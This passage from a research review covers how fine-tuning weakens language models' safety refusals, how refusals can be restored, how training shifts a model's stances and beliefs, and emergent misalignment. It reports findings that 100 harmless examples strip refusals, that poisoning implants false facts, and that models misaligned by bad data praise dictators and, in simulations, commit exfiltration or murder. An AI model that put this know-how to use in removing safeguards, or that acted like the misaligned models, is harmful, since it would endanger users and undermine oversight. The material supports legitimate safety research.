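Mixing the 100 harmful examples into the math or database sets still produced rates between 94% and 99%. This fits the finding from poisoning experiments that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data.

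### One hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most striking results for harmless data in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca examples, along with versions of each model that had first been trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra examples of refusing harmful requests.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. Here it made five passes through the data in batches of 20, so training on 100 examples updated the weights only 25 times. LoRA, a very common method that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which limits how much the model can change. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers, averaged over two random seeds.

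| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, unmodified | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
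| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

Under full fine-tuning, 100 examples raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0–7% to 60–86%. Extra safety training gave little lasting protection. All four versions with extra refusals started at 0%, but after 100 examples, three of them were about as unsafe as the unmodified model or worse. Dolly gave similar results, with rates of 65–80%. So did a Llama model whose extra safety training used preference pairs instead of demonstrations. Its rate rose from 0% to 67% after 100 examples and was 68% after 5,000.

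If failure means giving unsafe answers to half of all harmful requests, the breakdown point is at most 100 harmless examples. It could be much lower, because 100 was the smallest number tested. Guo and colleagues compare the pattern to a phase transition, but without testing fewer examples they can't show that the rise in unsafe answers was sudden.

To compare refusals with another learned ability, Guo and colleagues trained separate copies of the models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. Recall of news articles, scored by overlap with the right answer, fell from 46.2 to 39.8 for Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 for Qwen. They conclude that harmless fine-tuning damages refusals disproportionately.

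### General knowledge suffered too

Their own results complicate this conclusion. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the unmodified Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model trained on 5,000 examples had lost nearly all the knowledge that this test can detect, so its lost refusals are little evidence that refusals are especially fragile.

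After fine-tuning on 100 examples, both models lost a larger share of their safe answers than of their MMLU margin over guessing. Llama lost 74% of its safe answers and 31% of its margin, while Qwen lost 61% and 9%. The difference is too large to dismiss, though some of it could come from the tests, since choosing among four answers is easier than writing one.

With LoRA, 100 examples did not weaken the unmodified models' refusals. Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4%, and its MMLU score barely changed. The collapse after 100 examples therefore reflects the training method as much as the fragility of refusals.

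The LoRA runs with 5,000 examples may be the best evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 44.8%, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 65.3% and its score on a reading test rose. But the same training raised the unmodified Qwen model's rate of unsafe answers only from 7.3% to 9.1%, so refusals are not unusually fragile in every model.

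The results also depend on the safety test. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the unmodified model gave safe answers to 45% of the requests, and the version trained on 10,000 extra refusals gave safe answers to 90%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, that version gave safe answers to only 47%. The fine-tuning erased nearly all the benefit of the extra safety training but left the model about as safe as the original. In the main test, the original model's own refusals collapsed too.

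### Which harmless data weaken refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared five harmless data sets on seven chat models and one mixture-of-experts model (which uses only part of its network for each token). They used LoRA with 1,600 examples and repeated each run with three seeds. Three of the data sets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests), were instruction-style, with many kinds of requests. The other two each contained a single type of task, school math problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with.

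| Model | Before | After instruction-style data | After task-style data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 10–24% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 7–48% | 0.3–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10–36% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |

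Fine-tuning the seven main models on Alpaca raised compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs. Dolly did so in 18 runs and Code-Alpaca in 15. Task-style data mostly had little effect, and some models complied slightly less after training on it. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on math problems.

The difference may arise because instruction-style data trains a model to answer any kind of request directly, while math problems look less like the harmful requests in the tests. Neither the OLMo result nor the damage from Code-Alpaca fits this explanation perfectly. Cao and colleagues do not establish which features of the data matter.

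Changing only the random seed shifted compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. After fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca, for example, Qwen3-14B's compliance rate was 10%, 13% or 36%, depending on the seed. Full fine-tuning, which Cao and colleagues tried on two models, gave higher rates (41 to 84%) and a wider spread, with three runs of Llama on Dolly ranging from 54% to 84%. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and data set under LoRA, some seeds fell above the 10-point threshold and others below it, so a study with one seed could have reported either result.

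Cao and colleagues also checked compliance partway through training, using one seed for each combination. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise in compliance was 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400, 20 after 800 and 22 after 1,600. The rise slowed after 400 examples, partly because the learning rate fell during training. A test on a small amount of data would therefore have given some warning of this damage, but not of the sudden collapse in the hypothetical behavior B.

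In one study, choosing harmless examples by their gradients gave only limited protection. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data, then trained three starting versions of Llama on the 100 least similar. The resulting models gave unsafe answers to 53 to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63 to 83% after training on random examples. With a second ranking method, the rates were 62 to 71%, and one version did worse than with random examples.

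### What changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still represents the harmfulness of a request but no longer turns this into a refusal. Their argument starts from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive an output is to changes in the weights:

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing harmful request i, and N is the number of requests. A small change Δ in the weights shifts the model's distribution of answers by about ½ ΔᵀFΔ. If F has one very large eigenvalue, a small step along the corresponding eigenvector has a large effect on that distribution.

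Among the 64 strongest directions in each block of weights, the top one accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. In one of the last layers, the shares were 72% and 22%. Refusals thus seem to depend on fewer directions than science questions do. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in part of the final layer had grown 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science questions.

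This growth may be more a result of the loss of refusals than its cause. Gradients tend to be larger for answers to which a model assigns low probability, so a model that has stopped refusing would tend to have a larger F for refusals, whatever made it stop. Extra safety training had also reduced these eigenvalues about a hundredfold. By the formula, this should have made refusals harder to disturb, but refusals still collapsed. ASAM, a training method that favors flat regions of the loss, is a more direct test. With 100 examples, it lowered the unmodified Qwen model's rate of unsafe answers from 64% to 33%, but Llama's only from 75% to 63%.

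Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's state at the point where the answer begins restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is less informative than it looks, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token. Copying earlier layers had a smaller effect, which is better evidence that the change builds up late in the network.

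Cao and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuned models still represent harmfulness. For each original model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the probes unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, scoring a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. This held even for a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

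The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer. There the probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Models whose compliance had risen more kept less separation (rank correlation −0.87).

These results support the idea that the models still recognize harmful requests, rather than having forgotten how to. They fit less well with an explanation based only on the last layers, because the change was visible by the middle of the network in five of the eight models. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The near-perfect probe scores also partly reflect differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless requests. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless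 requests, measured at the end of the request.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked the directions in its activations that produce refusals. Harmful requests activated these directions less and less, and the directions also moved. They therefore argue that fine-tuning displaces the structure behind refusals, and that generic forgetting doesn't adequately explain the damage. Their remedy penalizes changes along those directions during training.

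The two accounts are compatible if recognizing harm and deciding to refuse depend on different directions. Cao and colleagues found some evidence for this in models with weakened refusals, where the direction associated with refusing kept a median of 43% of its separation and the direction associated with harmfulness kept all of its separation.

### Restoring refusals

If a model still recognizes harmful requests, a little training should be enough to make it refuse them again. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Starting the model's answer with an apology also reduced unsafe answers, without any training. This cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256.

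Zhang, He and colleagues restored refusals by training each model ten times on a single safety example, which an optimization procedure had chosen from 256 candidates. In models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, this lowered the rate of harmful responses from 95.5% to 0% for Llama, from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen, all below their original rates. Skills learned from harmless data were almost unchanged. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on database queries had raised its rate from 0% to 12.4%, and ten safety examples, the minimum its fine-tuning service accepts, brought it back to 0%.

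*Safety at One Shot* and Guo and colleagues checked for side effects mainly with general tests of knowledge and conversation. Training on one refusal ten times risks making a model refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and those tests could easily miss this. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the repair also lowered two fully fine-tuned models' scores on a reading test by 11 and 13 points.

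*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the refusal direction from the original model's weights into the fine-tuned model's, without further training. It builds on earlier work showing that removing this direction from a model's weights disables its refusals.

A small number of training examples can thus make these models stop refusing or start again. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can restore refusals by adding a few safety examples at the end. Someone who has the weights can skip that step or reverse it.

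### Are stock refusals easier to forget?

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trace the fragility of refusals to their wording. Half of the answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers. In their view, a stock refusal is an outlier because it is unlikely under the model's normal use of language and has little to do with the particular request, which makes it easy to learn but also easy to overwrite.

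Researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a safe answer specific to each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Before training, the gradient at its output layer was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, and 7.3 for specific answers. A refusal learned this way resembles a memorized phrase more than a response to the request. However, the gradients came from only four requests, and the specific answers also differed in length from the fixed ones.

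Their remedy, NEST, trains the model on safe answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, and then on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after the Alpaca training. "Assistant's answers" are the unedited responses of an existing assistant from the same model family.

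| Safe answers used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49% → 75% | 24% → 87% | 42% → 80% |
| Assistant's answers | 47% → 64% | 18% → 73% | 38% → 69% |
| NEST | 29% → 59% | 11% → 70% | 35% → 61% |

NEST gave the lowest rates before and after the harmless fine-tuning, but its final rates were still very high, at 59 to 70%. It is also unclear how much NEST slows forgetting. On Llama, the rate rose by 26 points with NEST, compared with 38 for fixed refusals. On Qwen it rose by 30 points, more than with either alternative, and on Mistral by 60, about the same as with fixed refusals. Much of NEST's benefit on Qwen and Mistral came from its lower starting rates.

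The gains were smaller with preference training, where NEST lowered the final rate of harmful answers by only 2 to 4 points after further fine-tuning on Alpaca. Answers that were less likely under the original model tended to go with larger safety losses, but the correlation was only 0.28 across all models and methods, and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause. Wording seems to contribute to the fragility of refusals but not to explain most of it.

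They also found that training on math problems is not always harmless. They trained two of their Llama models further on 7,473 math problems, going through the set three times. The refusal rate fell from 61% to 16% in the model first trained on fixed refusals, and from 68% to 34% in the one first trained with NEST. Most of Cao and colleagues' models kept refusing, which could be because they were trained on fewer math problems or because they had been through far more extensive safety training.

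### Comparing models that learned equally well

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object that many safety studies choose fine-tuning settings arbitrarily, whereas developers choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data to best improve the skill they are training. A method that appears to protect refusals may have just taught the model less, and one that appears to destroy them may have used settings that no developer would choose. They recommend comparing safety at a given level of the trained skill.

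Their own experiments used LoRA to fine-tune four models on four tasks with checkable answers. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so a developer would have kept training past the point where harmful answers were most common. A study that stopped early would have measured the model at that point.

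The next table shows the safety loss and the gain in skill for Llama-3.1-8B. The rows from Vishnubhotla and colleagues use the most accurate version for each task. The rows are only roughly comparable across studies, which used different safety tests and scored some skills differently.

| Study | Trained skill | Gain in skill score | Change in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | School math | +22.5 | +1.8 |
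| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Science problems with reasoning | +26.0 | −1.5 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Multiple-choice science | +9.3 | +1.4 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Yes-or-no reading questions | +18.8 | +2.7 |
| *Safety at One Shot* | School math | +8.2 | +6.1 |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Database queries | +71.9 | +17.0 |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Dialogue summaries | +28.8 | +29.4 |

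In the first four rows, the model learned a useful skill and stayed almost as safe as before. In the last two, it learned to write queries and summaries well but became much less safe.

Considering skill and safety together also changes how well defenses appear to work. The safest version of SafeLoRA, which adjusts a LoRA update to preserve safety training, cut Llama's rate of harmful answers after math training from 6.9% to 2.5%, but its math accuracy was only 50%, compared with 68% for ordinary LoRA. Another version struck a much better balance, cutting the rate of harmful answers to 3.2% with almost no loss of accuracy.

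Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found problems with the safety scores. Models trained to answer with a single letter sometimes did so when given harmful requests, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, so Qwen3-8B's apparent rise in unsafe answers from 7% to 36% after multiple-choice training is unreliable. The same problem could affect the scores of the heavily damaged models that Guo and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples. Safety tests also sometimes disagreed about the direction of the change. After math training, Llama-3.1-8B became safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

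The objection considerably weakens the claim that 100 harmless examples destroy refusals while leaving other abilities largely intact. Alpaca has no standard measure of skill, so it is unclear what the models gained from those examples, and full fine-tuning clearly harmed their general knowledge. But matching models on the trained skill does not show whether refusals are more fragile than other abilities that the training did not target. Comparing refusals with general knowledge in the same model is a better test. In the LoRA runs on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose by 39 points while its MMLU score fell by 3. Training therefore damaged refusals more than general knowledge for at least one widely used model and one common kind of data, though it took 5,000 examples rather than 100.

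## Fine-tuning experiments on values, beliefs and personas

Researchers use "values" for at least three things. Some measure stances, meaning the side a model takes on disputed questions such as immigration. Others measure factual beliefs, such as whether the model calls the rubber object in hockey a puck. A third group measures general character, meaning whether the model behaves well across unrelated subjects. Which of these is measured may affect whether values are harder to dislodge than refusals, as one might expect given that values affect answers on many subjects and refusals are often stock phrases.

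Fine-tuning can change a model's values, beliefs and persona. Stances tend to follow the training data. Beliefs mostly stay the same as long as the data contains far more true statements than false ones. Training on a few thousand examples of bad advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It is still unclear whether values are more resistant to fine-tuning than refusals.

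### Stances on disputed questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on 11 topics through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They asked each model 550 questions, 50 per topic, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. They averaged these probabilities to get the model's stance on each topic.

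They measured drift magnitude, the change in a stance's probability over a stage of training, and drift time, the share of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. For example, if support rises from 30% to 70% over 1,000 steps and is within the margin of error of 70% by step 200, the drift magnitude is 0.4 and the drift time is 0.2.

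Supervised fine-tuning moved stances early, in the direction of the data. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training Llama-3-3B, a small open model, on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of only 0.09. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and training the same model on it raised support by 15 points and neutrality by only 1. Neither data set was designed to teach opinions.

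Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on common data sets changes stances little, though some of the changes they measured are fairly large. The table shows the rise in support, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, and SimPO is a method similar to DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version.

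| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

Three of these nine changes were larger than the 15-point rise that Alpaca caused on immigration. DPO barely changed support on immigration and climate change but raised opposition on both by about 10 points.

When stances did not change, this may be because the preferred and rejected answers in common data sets usually take the same side and differ mainly in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues wrote supporting and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and labeled one side as preferred. When the data favored support, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the data favored opposition, which the model had rarely expressed, DPO shifted the model only partway toward opposition.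 PPO penalizes departures from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Stability under ordinary preference data is therefore weak evidence that a stance would persist after training on data designed to change it.

### How many opposing examples reverse a preference

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the training data expressed a given stance. They took US opinion survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, including 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. They built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights on these sets, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that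 compares several sampled answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones.

The outcome is an agreement score:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's, so a value of 0.5 means the model favors neither group.

All the training methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data when the test questions were reworded versions of the training questions. For example, a training set with 70% Democratic answers would typically give an agreement score above 0.7. On questions absent from the training data, the model's preference moved in the same direction but by less, and it leveled off once one side supplied more than about 70% of the examples. Adding general task data did not remove this exaggeration, but having the model reason before answering mostly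 did, and its answers then roughly matched the proportions in the data.

Liu and colleagues also tested how to undo a preference, starting from 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version to 0.5 when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, a balanced data set left the models close to where they had started, and reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing examples. With GRPO, no mixture of data restored balance in some of the models. One likely reason is that a model that almost always gives the same answer rarely samples the other one, so training has few chances to reinforce it.

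The breakdown point of a stance thus depends heavily on the training method. A share of the data is a natural measure of it, because every example on one side directly contradicts those on the other. This measure is less natural for a simple backdoor, since most clean text has no bearing on what a model should do after a rare trigger.

Training history also affected how easily further training changed a model's answers, so two models with the same agreement score can respond differently to the same further training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on the opposing group's answers and counted how many answers switched sides. Among models with three earlier stages of training, 25 to 28% of answers switched if the model had favored the same party after the first and last stages, compared with 62 to 83% if the later stages had reversed its first preference. The gap was smaller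 for models with two earlier stages, at 20 to 26% compared with 35 to 37%.

Preferences also spread through data that contained no opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school math, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' preferences differed in the same direction as those of the models that wrote the answers. This resembles subliminal learning, and it means that removing political text from training data does not rule out a shift in a model's stances.

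### Factual beliefs

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether repeating a falsehood can replace a fact a model already knows. They paired correct answers with plausible wrong ones, such as "puck" with "ball" for the rubber object in hockey, and wrote each version in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 such facts. They measured belief as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, the same kind of margin that Dai, Zhou and colleagues used for grammar.

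When 10% of the texts were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. This rose to 27 to 33% when half the texts were false, and to above 55% when at least 90% were, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range of 50% to 100% false texts, which conflicts with its detailed results.) Roughly another 25 to 35% of answers matched neither version, so with half the texts false, the models probably still gave the true answer slightly more often than the false one. If failure means giving the false answer more than half the time, the models began to fail somewhere between 50% and 90% false texts.

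The experiment's design favors the finding that beliefs are robust. The training data consisted entirely of statements about the tested facts, so when 10% of them were false, there were still nine true statements for every false one. Real web text might contain very few statements about an obscure fact, so a small number of false ones could form a majority. In the runs with only false texts, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps of four texts each, which is about 4,000 texts, or nearly 80 per fact.

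The averages also hide large differences between facts. The most and least affected questions were largely the same across model sizes and poison ratios. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized or time-specific ones, though one might expect familiar knowledge to be more secure. The hockey question was among the most frequent failures. Preferences tended to stay level for a while and then flip quickly, much like the hypothetical behavior B.

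Some of the change may reflect general damage to the models. Early checkpoints could give fluent explanations for their false answers, but after more than 1,000 training steps the explanations often broke down into loops or fragments. The models also did much worse on a test of common sense, though their scores on truthfulness and alignment tests mostly held steady. The falsehoods carried over only partly to Russian, where models that gave the false answer in English were more likely to give an unclear answer.

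### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of flawed examples can change its character and cause bad behavior on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things other than code.

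The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared in a control experiment where they presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

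*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the result to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight caused a similar degree of misalignment, and more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong ones, so removing only the most obviously bad examples might not help much. Equal amounts of bad data can also cause very different amounts of misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another of the same size produced only 20%.

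Emergent misalignment depends partly on how well the model learns the bad data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, looking for one that taught the advice equally well without making the model broadly misaligned, but none was clearly better. A data set that seems more dangerous than another may therefore only have been easier to learn in the same number of steps.

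Bad content may not be the only cause of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Fine-tuning of any kind may partly undo earlier alignment training, as it does for refusals.

The starting model also affects which questions get harmful answers after the bad fine-tuning. A question's harmlessness score in the pretrained model correlated at about 0.3 with its score after that fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned model's internal activations on a question, recorded before the bad fine-tuning, predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in later scores. Because some questions are more vulnerable than others, a single misalignment rate depends heavily on the choice of questions.

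### A change of character, or surface features of the data?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these experiments. Some think a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that bad examples shift it from a helpful assistant toward a malicious one. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this view and describes emergent misalignment as a change of disposition rather than an accumulation of separate errors. If this is right, a model's character is fragile, since bad data on one subject could affect its behavior on all of them. Others think the model generalizes from its training examples to similar prompts, and that how far the bad behavior spreads depends on incidental features such as the format of the data.

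Nadaf ran the best experiment supporting the first view. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and found that the four sets of differences shared far more directions than expected by chance. Nadaf took all of these measurements before any harmful fine-tuning.

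Nadaf then blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate in steps from 0.0% to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found something similar in four open models. Strengthening individual internal features, some related to deception and sarcasm, produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

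Nadaf's experiment does not separate the spread of misalignment from learning the bad advice, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning that advice. Blocking them only after training removed about a third of the misalignment. The original contrast between insecure code and the same code presented as educational also did not reappear in this model. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A small difference in the expected direction appeared only in the gradients at the first training step.

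The strongest evidence for the second view comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, it turned bad medical advice into functions that returned the same advice, and insecure code into conversations that recommended it. Code formats caused 52.5% less misalignment than advice formats on average. If the model were only inferring what kind of character gives such advice, the format should matter much less.

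They also found that misalignment was concentrated on prompts similar to the training data. They measured the distance between the original model's activations on each of 822 ordinary user prompts and its average activations on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between this distance and harmfulness after training averaged −0.73. This probably overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness for a single prompt, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

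Li, Dai and colleagues then compared these models with models prompted to be evil. The average correlation with distance was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models but only −0.08 for the prompted ones, so they argue that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona. However, the results varied considerably across the four models, and in Olmo-3.1-32B the evil prompt produced a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning did.

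Differences in answer length can also make results misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model again. The experiment used one model and mainly one data set, but it casts doubt on any estimate of how few examples repair a model's character when the good and bad examples differ in other ways.

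Even clearly misaligned models do not always have a consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fit it better. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned one every time, although they also gave harmful answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may also degrade a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

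The two views are compatible, since bad data could strengthen a malicious character that already exists in the model, while the format and subject of the data determine which prompts bring it out. Li, Dai and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed in similar internal directions, and that the similarity mostly vanished when one of the data sets was code. Nadaf's blocking experiment used advice data, so repeating it with the same advice rewritten as code would be a useful test. For now, the evidence that format matters is stronger than the evidence for a single underlying character, because it covers more models and does not depend on interpreting activations.

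### Which trained behaviors survive later training

Developers may also want to know how to train a value into a model so that it lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) studied versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct. In simulated scenarios, the average rate of murder and of exfiltration (secretly moving data out) was roughly 40 to 46% in the original model and far lower after training.

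De la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of a Qwen model, one that had learned the philosophy from fine-tuning alone and one that had first been midtrained on synthetic documents about it. They trained both further on harmless, generic examples answered by the original Qwen model. At the worst point, the version with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

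Fine-tuning on answers written by Claude, a different model, lowered Qwen's accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from about 70% to 48%. Generic training afterward brought accuracy back to 71% but weakened the effect of the philosophy training, raising the misconduct rate to 41%, close to the original level. Mixing 2,956 generic examples with the 9,963 philosophy examples from the start gave 69% accuracy and a misconduct rate of 4%. The order of the data mattered a great deal, although the runs with early and late mixing were not perfectly matched.

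Later training erased more of the behavior when it continued to update the same LoRA weights than when it added a new set or updated the whole model at a low learning rate. Most of these comparisons used one run each.

A simpler experiment also suggests that apparently superficial features of the training data influence how far a trained behavior spreads. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its answers to math questions in a box, then tested it on other kinds of questions. The model boxed 10% of those answers after training on the examples alone, and 95% when each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. Beginning each example with an unrelated sentence instead raised the rate to 63%, which the researchers could not explain.

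### Are values sturdier than refusals?

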